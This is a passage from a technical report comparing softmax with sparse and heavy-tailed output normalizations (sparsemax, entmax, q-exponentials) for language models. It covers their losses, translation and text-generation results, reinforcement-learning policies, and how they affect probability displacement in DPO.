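Σ p_i · z_i + H(p)

The sum is the average logit, which is highest when the top token has all the probability. H is an entropy, which rewards spreading the probability out. Different entropies lead to different normalizations:

- The Shannon entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, gives the softmax.
- T times the Shannon entropy gives the softmax at temperature T.
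- The Gini entropy, ½ Σ p_i (1 − p_i), gives sparsemax.
- The Tsallis entropy, Σ (p_i − p_i^α) / (α(α − 1)), gives entmax.

In the example, the softmax probabilities have an average logit of 1.49 and a Shannon entropy of 0.95, which add up to 2.44. Putting all the probability on "Yes" gives a lower total of 2. With the Gini entropy instead, the total for the softmax probabilities drops to 1.75, while the total for "Yes" alone stays at 2 and is now the higher of the two.

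Whether a normalization can produce zeros depends on the slope of its entropy near zero probability. Shannon entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero, so softmax gives every token some probability, however low its logit. The Gini and Tsallis entropies (for α above 1) rise at a finite rate, so a token with a low enough logit gets zero probability. *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (Roulet, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this condition to a wider class of normalizations.

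### The escort transform, q-exponentials and sigmoids

The escort transform comes from reinforcement learning, where the probabilities apply to actions. As *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) defines it, each probability is proportional to a power of the score's absolute value:

p_i = |z_i|^k / Σ_j |z_j|^k, with k at least 1

Only the absolute value of a score counts, so "Never" at −1 gets as much probability as "No" at 1, and "Maybe" at 0 gets none. Unlike with softmax, adding a constant to every score changes the probabilities.

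Mei and colleagues proposed the escort transform in 2020 because they found that softmax policies can learn slowly and depend heavily on their starting point, according to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022). Under softmax, an action's probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as its score rises, so a probability of 0.0001 barely changes. Under the escort transform with k = 2 and scores whose squares sum to one, the rate is 2√p · (1 − p). For the same action, that is about 0.02, or 200 times as fast, although the rate falls to zero when the score is exactly zero.

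The q-exponential replaces the ordinary exponential with

exp_q(x) = max(1 + (1 − q) · x, 0)^(1/(1 − q))

which approaches exp(x) as q approaches 1. A q-exponential policy sets p_i = exp_q(z_i − c), with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. If q is below 1, the function reaches zero for low scores. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that entmax belongs to this family, with q = 2 − α. If q is above 1, the function falls more slowly than an exponential, so unlikely options keep more probability. At q = 2, "Never" gets 0.172, over five times as much as under softmax.

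The terms and symbols in this area are easy to confuse. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) uses q for both the entropy and the exponential, but a higher q makes the entropy favor sparser distributions and the exponential favor denser ones. The review also describes an "escort distribution", formed by raising probabilities rather than scores to a power. For softmax probabilities, this is equivalent to changing the temperature.

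Separate sigmoids give each token its own value between 0 and 1, equal to 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i)). The four values in the table add up to 2.38, so they don't form a probability distribution. A model would have to divide them by their sum before sampling.

### Losses that tolerate zeros

Cross-entropy does not work with sparse outputs. If the correct token has a probability of zero, the loss is infinite, and a small change in the token's logit leaves the probability at zero, so the gradient gives no usable direction. Each entropy, however, comes with a matching loss. For a correct token y,

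loss = max over p of [Σ p_i · z_i + H(p)] − z_y

With the Shannon entropy, the maximum is 2.44, so the loss for "No" is 2.44 − 1 = 1.44, which is the ordinary cross-entropy. When a logit changes slightly, the maximum changes in proportion to that token's probability. The gradient is therefore the prediction minus the target for any choice of entropy H. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) explains that these losses are called Fenchel–Young losses after an inequality that guarantees they are never negative.

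| Normalization | Loss if "No" is correct | Gradient if "No" is correct | Loss if "Never" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.44 | (0.644, −0.763, 0.087, 0.032) | 3.44 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 1.06 | (0.831, −0.831, 0, 0) | 3.06 |
| Sparsemax | 1.00 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 3.00 |

If "Never" is the correct token, its loss under entmax and sparsemax is finite even though its probability is zero. Its gradient is −1, the strongest possible upward push. The gradient is zero only for wrong tokens that already have zero probability.

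The entmax loss also reaches exactly zero once the correct token's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax (α = 2), 2 at α = 1.5 and 5 at α = 1.2. Cross-entropy with softmax never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the logits apart.

A sparse normalization does not force a model to ignore rare tokens. If the correct token varies, the average gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the true frequencies, so it is zero only when the two match. Sparsemax can match any frequencies if the logits are free to move, for example when each logit equals its token's frequency.

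### Word inflection and translation

Peters and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to inflect words, such as turning "draw" and the label "past participle" into "drawn". One model covered 86 languages with about 10,000 examples each, and another covered 102 languages with about 1,000 each. With softmax attention throughout, only the output normalization and its loss differed:

| Output | Accuracy, 10,000 examples per language | Accuracy, 1,000 examples per language |
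|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.15% | 82.55% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 94.36% | 84.88% |
| Sparsemax | 94.59% | 84.95% |

The best model on the larger dataset put all its probability on a single word form for 81 percent of the validation examples. For "draw", it gave nonzero probability to exactly three forms, including "drawn" and the regular but wrong "drawed".

In translation, entmax with α = 1.5 beat softmax in all six directions that Peters and colleagues tested. From English to German, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 21.86 to 22.42, while sparsemax lowered it to 20.82. These runs replaced softmax in both the attention and the output. When the researchers varied the two separately for German to English, nearly all of the effect came from the output, where the best α was about 1.33. At α = 1.5, the model gave a nonzero probability to an average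 of 16 words out of 17,993.

*Speeding Up Entmax* (Tezekbayev, Nikoulina and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison using transformers, changing only the output. It also tested a faster variant, α-ReLU, which uses the entmax formula with a fixed threshold instead of one recalculated for each prediction. α-ReLU has its own loss, whose gradient is again the output minus the target. With a threshold of 0.33, the logits in the example would become 0.449, 0.029, 0 and 0, which don't add up to one. In the trained models, the outputs added up to about 1.24 on one test set and 1.09 on another.

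| Output | German to English (47M parameters) | English to German (75M) | English to Russian (75M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 35.3 | 28.7 | 22.4 |
| Sparsemax | 35.5 | 26.6 | 19.6 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 36.6 | 28.6 | 23.9 |
| α-ReLU, α = 1.5 | 37.3 | 28.6 | 24.6 |

Sparse outputs also nearly eliminated a known fault of translation models, in which the most probable translation is an empty one. Softmax always gives the end-of-text token some probability, even at the start of a text. If that probability is 0.001, the empty translation is more probable than a 20-word translation in which every word has a probability of 0.7, because 0.7 to the power of 20 is about 0.0008. From English to German, the empty string was more probable than the model's own translation in 29.8 percent of cases with softmax and 0.2 percent with entmax. This is the clearest case of exact zeros removing a fault that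 softmax helps cause, but it concerns the search for the most probable text, not fine-tuning.

### Language models

In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) with the entmax loss on Wikipedia articles and on books. They chose α = 1.2 for Wikipedia and 1.3 for books. On the larger Wikipedia dataset, the model gave nonzero probability to an average of 2,532 of its 50,257 tokens, ranging from 1 to 28,364 depending on the context.

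Perplexity was unsuitable for comparing the models, because it becomes infinite if a single correct token has zero probability. The main substitute adds a small number ε to every probability, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and then calculates perplexity as usual. By this measure, entmax and softmax were close on the larger Wikipedia dataset (13.23 and 13.29) and on books (10.70 and 10.80), but softmax was better on the smaller Wikipedia dataset (13.91 and 12.74). The drawback is that this measure scores an altered distribution that has no zeros.

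Another of their measures, the sparsemax score, handles zero probabilities by adding the correct token's probability to the Gini entropy of the prediction. Entmax scored higher on all three datasets, for example 0.694 to 0.683. The score may favor entmax, because it comes from the sparsemax loss, which belongs to the same family as the loss used to train the entmax model.

People also rated the text on a scale from 1 to 5. For story completion, entmax scored 3.6 for engagement, compared with 3.2 for the softmax model with nucleus sampling, which leaves out unlikely tokens. For conversation, the scores were 3.9 and 3.3. The two methods tied on fluency on both tasks. The raters didn't see text sampled from the full softmax, so we can't use their scores to separate the benefit of entmax training from the benefit of removing unlikely tokens.

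In these experiments, the best α was generally lower for more open-ended tasks. It was 2 for most inflection settings, about 1.3 to 1.5 for translation and 1.2 to 1.3 for general text, though conversation was an exception at 1.5. The models and selection criteria differed too much for a firm conclusion, but a normalization that works well for tasks with one right answer may rule out too many acceptable outputs in open-ended tasks.

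### Has a large recent model used anything else?

No developer of a large language model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have reported training it with a different output normalization. The closest recent evidence comes from Roulet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested a range of losses, including entmax, on language models in pretraining, SFT and distillation (training one model to match another's probabilities). They report that α = 1.5 performed well on several tasks. They also trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to sort images into 1,000 classes, and its accuracy was 76.87 percent with cross-entropy, 77.56 percent with the entmax loss at α = 1.5 and 76.06 percent with the sparsemax loss. They did not test preference optimization.

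Most other recent work on entmax concerns attention. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models with entmax attention, and *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) made such models faster on long texts. *LENS* (Liu, Ullah and Kumar, 2026) replaced the attention softmax and layer normalization with small neural networks. These results don't show how a model would behave with a different output normalization.

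*AdaSplash-2* switched the attention in a trained softmax model to entmax. Performance dropped at first but did not collapse, and after further pretraining it was roughly level with models trained from scratch. The same procedure at the output layer could produce a sparse version of an existing language model for testing, without training one from scratch, though success with attention doesn't guarantee that it would work there.

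### A sigmoid head for judging answers

*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) uses sigmoids to estimate how good a response is. If "I will begin" and "I will start" are both good translations, a softmax has to split the probability between "begin" and "start", so each can look doubtful. Separate sigmoids can give both tokens a high value.

Sigmoids alone don't solve the problem, because each training example still marks only one token as correct. If "begin" is correct in half of the examples and wrong in the other half, its best sigmoid value is 0.5. Dinh and Niehues therefore also changed the loss. At each position, their training raised the sigmoid value of the correct token and lowered the values of ten sampled tokens. They never sampled tokens that were strong candidates under the original softmax.

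They added the sigmoids to finished models as an extra output layer and left the rest of each model unchanged. The table shows how well different scores correlated with the estimated quality of the models' own English-to-German translations, where 1 is a perfect correlation. "Boosted softmax" is an earlier method that gives each strong candidate the combined softmax probability of all the strong candidates.

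| Model | Parameters | Softmax | Boosted softmax | Sigmoid head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Base | 62M | 0.199 | 0.367 | 0.586 |
| DeltaLM | 830M | 0.165 | 0.291 | 0.515 |
| OLMo | 1B | 0.195 | 0.398 | 0.606 |
| Tower | 7B | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.468 |

Boosting achieved between 36 and 83 percent of the sigmoid head's improvement without replacing the softmax. With Tower, it did better than the sigmoid head for Spanish and Korean. All the text still came from the original softmax, so the experiment doesn't show what text a model would generate with sigmoids at its output.

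### Computing cost and missing gradients

Softmax needs one pass over the vocabulary to add up the exponentials. Entmax also has to find its threshold, either by sorting the logits or by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains it. For α = 1.5 in the example, the threshold must be between 0 and 0.5. At the midpoint, 0.25, the probabilities add up to 0.625 instead of 1, so the threshold must be lower. They add up to 0.906 at 0.125, which is still too low, and to 1.07 at 0.0625, which is too high. With further halving, the search converges to 0.089.

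In 2019, Peters and colleagues processed 14,500 words per second in training with softmax, 13,000 with entmax computed by a partial sort for α = 1.5, and 10,500 with entmax computed by bisection. Tezekbayev and colleagues found that softmax produced translations almost twice as fast as entmax with a full sort, and that α-ReLU was as fast as softmax. Roulet and colleagues report that their bisection method, designed for modern chips, adds negligible computation. Computing time is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid entmax.

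The missing gradients may be a more serious obstacle. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) points out that a wrong token with zero probability receives no training signal, and that a sparse normalization discards the order of the tokens it excludes. At α = 1.5, "Maybe" and "Never" both have zero probability, although their logits differ. If 16 of 17,993 words have nonzero probability, small changes to the logits can alter the probabilities in only 15 independent directions, compared with 17,992 under softmax. The paper argues that this makes training slower and less stable.

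Their experiments were on recommendation systems, and results from translation only partly agree with theirs. Sparsemax did badly on the two larger translation datasets, as they would predict. But entmax with α = 1.5 improved about as fast per training step as softmax, and its final results were as good or better. A token with zero probability also gets its full training signal back as soon as it is the correct answer. The risk is greater for training that needs to rank unlikely tokens against each other.

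Tokens inside the support can have the opposite problem. If two tokens share all the probability, raising one logit by 0.01 under sparsemax moves 0.005 of probability, whether the split is 50–50 or 99–1. Under softmax it moves 0.0025 at 50–50 and only 0.0001 at 99–1. Peters and colleagues note that the sparsemax response depends only on which tokens are in the support and suggest that other values of α may give more informative gradients.

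### Removing unlikely tokens only when sampling

Developers can also get exact zeros without changing how they train a model. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. In the example, top-k with k = 2 gives "Yes" 0.731 and "No" 0.269. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 also keeps "Maybe", because "Yes" and "No" add up to only 0.881.

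*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods solve the same kind of problem as the normalizations above, balancing the average score against a penalty, sometimes with a limit on which tokens are allowed. Sparsemax can also be used as a sampling method, on the logits of a model trained with softmax. The choice of sampling method can matter a great deal. A new method from the paper, which aims to cover good alternatives across several samples, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark from 53.0 to 71.6 percent at a high temperature, without any additional training.

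But sampling methods don't change the loss or its gradients. During training on a fixed dataset, "Never" still has a probability of 0.032, receives a gradient and takes part in the squeezing effect. The sampling method can affect what the model learns only when the model trains on its own samples, because the method then helps determine which responses it trains on.

Martins and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the zeros are already there during training. The table gives their adjusted perplexity on the larger Wikipedia dataset, where lower is better:

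| Sampling method | Trained with cross-entropy | Trained with entmax loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 21.90 | 46.58 |
| Nucleus | 15.51 | 43.19 |
| Entmax | 20.69 | 13.23 |

Entmax did best when the model had also been trained with it, but did worse than nucleus sampling when applied to a model trained with cross-entropy. Part of the difference probably comes from scale, since training with each loss produces logits that suit its own normalization. Swapping the normalization of a trained model is therefore a poor test of what training with the new normalization would do.

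## Would another normalization spread the displaced probability differently?

One could test whether the softmax causes the squeezing effect by replacing it in a language model, running DPO or RLHF, and measuring where the probability goes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The available evidence is a calculation, a few similar experiments, and work on reinforcement learning outside language.

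### The nearest experiments on language models

Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *TS2*, fine-tuned pretrained language models with sparse losses, but they used SFT and no rejected responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B on about 61,000 examples from UltraFeedback. Each model then wrote 32 responses to each of 805 prompts, and a reward model picked the best one and estimated how likely it was to beat GPT-4's response. The results for Llama were:

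| Training loss | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.8% |
| Sparsemax loss | 12.9% |
| Entmax loss, α = 1.5 | 13.5% |
| TS2 | 33.1% |

The two plain sparse losses did badly, but the cause may be how the models generated text. In a separate comparison, a model that used sparsemax for both training and generation had a competitive win rate, but the win rate collapsed when a model trained with sparsemax generated text with a softmax. The sparsemax loss gives no further gradient once the correct token's logit exceeds all others by 1. Under a softmax, each wrong token can then have up to 37 percent of the correct token's probability. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the correct token could have a probability as low as 0.00002.

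TS2 fixes this by adding a penalty on the softmax probability of tokens outside the sparsemax support, and it generates text with an ordinary softmax. Its responses varied more in meaning than the cross-entropy model's (12.8 against 10.0 on a scale from 0 to 100). The cross-entropy model's chosen tokens had an average probability of about 0.90. The average was lower, though still above 0.8, for TS2 and for the model that used sparsemax in both training and generation. Fine-tuning with a sparse loss can therefore leave a model's probability less concentrated than fine-tuning with cross-entropy does. Because SFT has no rejected responses, the experiment can't show where probability goes when training makes a rejected response less likely.

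In the closest experiment with reinforcement learning, Li, Xu and colleagues (*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, 2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems and removed every token whose probability was less than about two millionths of the top token's. They did this because the fast software that samples responses and the precise software that computes gradients give slightly different probabilities, and the relative error can be largest for unlikely tokens. Training with the cutoff stayed stable, while ordinary training collapsed early. With the cutoff and another correction combined, the best score on a 2025 mathematics competition was 27 percent higher than the best score from ordinary training.

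So exact zeros don't necessarily harm reinforcement learning. But the remaining tokens still have softmax probabilities and the usual softmax gradient. In the earlier example about the sky, the cutoff would remove none of the four tokens, so the squeezing effect would be unchanged.

*SparsePO* (2024) learns which tokens of a response should count toward the reward and the KL penalty. Its sparsity is in the preference loss rather than the output normalization, so it doesn't directly test whether another normalization would spread the displaced probability differently.

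### A calculation with free logits

The following is a calculation for a single prediction whose logits can move freely. It is not a finding about language models.

Under entmax, each token in the support has a weight s_i = p_i^(2 − α), which determines how strongly its probability reacts to a change in the logits:

Δp_i ≈ s_i · (Δz_i − average of all Δz, weighted by s)

With softmax (α = 1), a token's weight is its probability, so likely tokens react most. With sparsemax (α = 2), every token in the support has weight 1, so they all react equally.

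Suppose training lowers log p_y with a small step of size η. Writing S for the sum of the weights, the logits change by

Δz_i = η · (s_y / p_y) · s_i / S for every other token in the support

Δz_y = −η · (s_y / p_y) · (1 − s_y / S)

Putting these into the first formula shows that another token i gains probability only if

s_i + s_y > Σ s_j² / Σ s_j

At α = 1, the condition is the softmax rule from before, p_i > Σp_j² − p_y. At α = 1.5, the squared weights are the probabilities, which sum to one, so the condition becomes √p_i + √p_y > 1 / Σ√p_j. For sparsemax, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so every other token in the support gains, and all by the same amount.

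The table shows what happens in the sky example when training lowers the probability of "loud" to 0.0023, the level a softmax reaches with one step of size 1.

| Normalization | Step size needed | blue | clear | grey | loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Softmax | 1 | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Entmax, α = 1.2 | 0.145 | 0.635 | 0.287 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
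| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.008 | 0.610 | 0.301 | 0.087 | 0.002 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.603 | 0.303 | 0.093 | 0.002 |

Softmax raises only "blue", α = 1.5 raises "blue" and "clear", and sparsemax raises all three equally. For small steps, "clear" starts to gain just above α = 1.4, and "grey" between 1.6 and 1.7. At α = 1.2 and 1.3, the values that worked best for general text in earlier experiments, only "blue" gains here, but at 1.2 it gains less than half as much as under softmax.

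An even spread is not always desirable. If training pushes "blue" down from 0.600 to 0.439, softmax leaves "loud" at 0.011, while sparsemax divides the lost probability equally and raises "loud" to 0.064. This matters for on-policy training, which mostly penalizes likely tokens, because sparsemax would raise a nonsensical continuation as much as a sensible one if both were in the support.

### Why the step size can reverse the answer

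The table compares normalizations after the same fall in "loud", but they need very different step sizes to produce that fall. The factor s_y / p_y in the formulas equals p_y^(1 − α). For "loud", it is 1 under softmax, 10 at α = 1.5 and 100 under sparsemax. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the corresponding values are 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000.

With the same step of size 1 for all of them, the picture changes:

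| Normalization | blue | clear | grey | loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Entmax, α = 1.2 | 0.788 | 0.193 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.603 | 0.303 | 0.093 | 0 |

With the oversized step, entmax concentrates probability more than softmax does, because the step raises the logit of "blue" much more than that of "clear" or "grey". This doesn't happen with sparsemax, where the step raises all three logits by the same amount.

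The first comparison is probably closer to what DPO would do with a small learning rate, because DPO's push weakens once the rejected response has fallen far enough relative to the chosen one. A single update could overshoot before then, but developers often cap the size of an update, which would help prevent this. Logits also have a different scale in a model trained with entmax, so a step of size 1 would not have the same effect in each model.

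### When the token reaches zero

Once sparsemax gives "loud" zero probability, its log-probability is undefined and provides no usable gradient. With small steps, training would therefore move only the 0.01 that "loud" had at the start. Under softmax, training continues to push "loud" down and take probability from "clear" and "grey".

The loss that matches each normalization stays defined when a token's probability is zero, but it again concentrates the displaced probability on tokens that are already likely. Its gradient is the prediction minus the target, so pushing one token away raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. While "loud" is in the support, sparsemax therefore distributes the probability it loses among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. After "loud" has left, its logit keeps falling and the others keep rising at unequal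 rates. With K tokens in the support, a token then gains probability only if it is above 1/K. Three tokens remain here, and "clear" is at 0.303, just below one third, so it starts to lose probability.

After many small steps with a total size of about 1.2, "blue" has all the probability, whereas a softmax model would give it about 0.72. At α = 1.5, the matching loss favors only "blue" from the start. The even spread in the first table thus depends on combining sparsemax with the logarithm, not on sparsemax alone.

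### Chosen and rejected tokens in the same place

The calculation so far covers only pushing a token down. Where the chosen and rejected responses diverge, DPO also pushes a token up in the same prediction. Under softmax, the normalizing terms from the two pushes cancel, so the chosen token never loses probability if the logits can change independently. Under entmax with α above 1, they don't cancel, because the push on each token has its own factor p^(1 − α).

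Suppose "loud" starts at 0.0001, with the difference added to "clear", and DPO favors "grey" over "loud". At α = 1.5, a step of size 0.01 on the difference in log-probabilities has this effect:

| | blue | clear | grey | loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.310 | 0.090 | 0.0001 |
| After | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.048 | 0 |

The chosen token has lost almost half its probability, whereas a softmax would have raised it slightly. Most of the loss comes from the large push on a very unlikely token. With infinitely small steps, "grey" would lose less than 0.001 before "loud" reached zero. Even so, a normalization intended to reduce squeezing could introduce likelihood displacement where it cannot occur under softmax.

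In real training, the logits also can't move freely. In the earlier four-token model, a DPO step that favored "No" over "Never" raised the logit of "Yes" from 2 to 3 and left the logit of "No" at 1. If the hidden vector had moved the same way under entmax with α = 1.5, the probability of "No" would have dropped from 0.169 to exactly zero. The redistribution formula describes only the last stage, from logits to probabilities, and can't correct a logit that moved for another reason.

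### Policies that get stuck

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns each action a probability, as a language model does for tokens. Researchers have compared normalizations for policies directly, though mostly on problems with few actions. One reason for these comparisons is a flaw in softmax policies that Mei and colleagues called the gravity well in 2020, in which training moves toward a good but suboptimal action and then takes a long time to leave it.

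For example, suppose the best of three actions has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, the second has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.60, and the third has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.39. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The table gives the initial change in each probability per unit of step size.

| Normalization | Best action | Second action | Third action |
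|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.0004 | +0.101 | −0.100 |
| Escort transform, power 2 | +0.018 | +0.840 | −0.858 |
| Sparsemax | +0.367 | +0.267 | −0.633 |

The best action loses probability under softmax, although training uses perfect information about the rewards. Its logit rises, but the second action's logit rises much more. The mechanism resembles squeezing, because softmax scales each action's update by the probability it already has. With the escort transform, the best action gains probability, but the second action still gains far more. With sparsemax, the best action gains the most.

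This agrees with the general results in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, which finds a strong gravity well for softmax, a weak one for the escort transform, and none for a method that stores the probabilities directly and moves them to the nearest valid distribution after each update. Sparsemax uses the same projection. However, the method needs an estimated value for every action, and the paper describes extending it to neural networks as an open problem. Sparsemax can run on a neural network, but if the best action started with zero probability, it would get no gradient from the average reward.

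The paper also measures how quickly a policy can unlearn a mistake. It considers two actions, makes n updates in favor of one, then reverses the rewards and counts the updates needed to get back. Its theorems give the following for 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1:

| Method | Updates needed to unlearn |
|---|---|
| Softmax, gradient of average reward | At least 1,000 |
| Escort transform, gradient of average reward | At least 1,000 |
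| Stored probabilities with projection | 10 |
| Softmax, cross-entropy toward the action that now looks best | At most 55 |

The escort transform has no advantage here, but changing the loss while keeping the softmax removes most of the delay. The cross-entropy update can sometimes lower the average reward. A modified version, which pushes down all the other actions equally, provably avoids this and has no gravity well either. In tests on small decision problems, the cross-entropy methods matched projection on hard planning tasks where the usual softmax method failed to find the best policy in reasonable time.

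*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* also keeps the softmax. If three actions have average rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy almost always picks the first, the usual update nearly vanishes. This is because it multiplies any surprise in the reward by the difference between the chosen action and the policy's prediction, which is almost zero. The alternative changes only the chosen action's score, by the full amount of the surprise. If rewards are noisy, that score drifts up and down until the policy tries something else. In experiments with three actions and in larger simulated environments, the alternative matched or beat the usual update.

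So a different normalization can fix a stuck policy, but so can a different loss or a different estimate of the gradient. The comparison with language models is also loose, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each of many positions and starts from pretrained weights.

*A Large Deviations Perspective on Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Jongeneel, Kuhn and Li, 2023) extends convergence-rate guarantees for softmax policies to a wide range of other normalizations. The result covers only training that starts near the best policy, and it assumes a separate set of scores for every situation, with no shared network.

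### Heavier tails instead of zeros

The strongest experimental evidence for replacing the standard policy supports giving unlikely actions more probability. In *q-Exponential Family For Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested q-exponential policies on tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling simulated robots. They replaced the normal distribution, the standard choice for these tasks, with versions that had either heavier tails or a limited range. They trained some policies on the actions those policies took and others on fixed datasets of recorded actions.

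Heavy-tailed policies generally did better. Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, was the most stable across methods and tasks. Policies with a limited range had a problem with recorded data, because some actions could fall outside the range and have zero probability. Off-policy preference optimization with a sparse output would face the same problem whenever a response contained a token with zero probability.

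However, heavier tails would not reduce squeezing. The redistribution rule also holds for the q-exponential at q = 2, which corresponds to α = 0. If training pushes down "loud" in the sky example, a step of size 1 lowers its probability by only 0.000002 but raises that of "blue" by 0.0005. "Blue" gains about 280 times as much as "loud" loses, compared with about 6 times for a small step under softmax. A heavy-tailed output would therefore move probability slowly, but almost all of it would come from tokens that the training example did not penalize.

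Results from robotics are hard to transfer to language models. A heavy tail in a continuous space lets a robot try movements somewhat further from its usual ones, whereas the tail in a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in a given context.

### A sparse policy that chooses words

The closest evidence on sparse policies for choosing tokens comes from prompt tuning, the search for a short text that makes a fixed model perform a task well. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024) builds on RLPrompt, which picks the words of a prompt by reinforcement learning. RLPrompt often produces strings of unrelated words that work but make no sense to people.

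The policy estimates the value of every next token and converts these values into probabilities with a softmax. It uses OPT-125M, a small language model from 2022, whose weights and output layer stay fixed while a small network between them is trained. The output layer must therefore represent values for 50,272 tokens with just 768 numbers, which makes errors unavoidable. Training on the policy's own choices gives likely tokens more weight, so the errors are larger for unlikely tokens, some of which get values that are much too high.

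A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. If 40,000 tokens have a probability of 0.00001 each, the policy will pick one of them 40 percent of the time. Choi and colleagues replaced the Shannon entropy in the training objective with the Tsallis entropy that produces sparsemax, so the policy gives zero probability to all but the tokens with the highest estimated values. They also removed about 80 percent of the vocabulary in advance, keeping the 10,000 tokens that were most likely under the original language model.

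The experiments tested the method on classifying text from a few examples, changing the style of a text, and finding words that describe an image. The classification prompts were for RoBERTa-large, an older language model. The paper reports better results and more natural prompts than earlier methods. Removing part of the vocabulary did not work well on its own, which suggests that the sparse policy contributed to the results.

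The experiment shows that a sparse output can limit the harm from the narrow output layer, at least during exploration. The layer's errors remain, but the policy stops acting on many of them. It would still act on an unlikely token if the token's estimated value was high enough to keep it in the support.

However, this training teaches the policy by reducing the squared error of its value estimates. Unlike preference optimization, it has no step that directly pushes down a rejected token's log probability. The redistribution rule therefore doesn't apply, and better prompts don't show that a sparse output would protect a chosen response during DPO.

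## Can preference optimization work when probabilities may be zero?

DPO compares the logarithms of probabilities, and zero has no logarithm. If a sparse output gave a chosen or rejected response a probability of exactly zero, the DPO loss would contain an infinite term. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty in RLHF, not from the softmax at the model's output, so whether another function could replace it depends on that penalty.

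### The derivation of DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective. For one prompt, the goal is to find the response probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. Every response must therefore offer the same gain per unit of added probability, which means that

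r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + C

with the same constant C for every response to the prompt. Solving for π(y) gives the softmax over whole responses from the start of this report, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z, which Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, call a Boltzmann distribution, after its counterpart in physics. The constant C is β · log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 responses of 20 tokens, so nobody can compute it. DPO avoids the problem by using pairs. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer the chosen response to the rejected one with probability σ(r_c − r_r). Both rewards contain the same C, so it cancels:

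r_c − r_r = β · log(π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)) − β · log(π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r))

DPO puts the model in training in place of the unknown best π and maximizes the probability of the choices people made.

Suppose there are only three possible responses and β is 1:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Best probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
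| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

Z is 4.71 and its logarithm is 1.55, so each response's log-ratio is 1.55 below its reward. The differences between log-ratios therefore equal the differences between rewards. The derivation works however the model computes its token probabilities, as long as none of these responses has zero probability.

### Other penalties and their link functions

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced the KL penalty with other members of a family called f-divergences. Writing t for the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y), the penalty is

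Σ π_ref(y) · f(t)

where f(1) = 0. The usual KL penalty has f(t) = t · log t. The same argument as before gives r(y) = β · f′(t) + C, where f′ is the slope of f. The slope takes the place of the logarithm in the loss and so becomes its link function. Any constant in the link cancels between the two responses.

The table shows how much more reward a response must have, in units of β, than a response whose probability has not changed:

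| Penalty | Link | If t = 10 | If t = 0.1 | As t approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | log t | 2.3 | −2.3 | −∞ |
| Forward KL (the two models swapped) | −1/t | 0.9 | −9 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2t / (1 + t)) | 0.6 | −1.7 | −∞ |
| Chi-squared | t | 9 | −0.9 | −1 |
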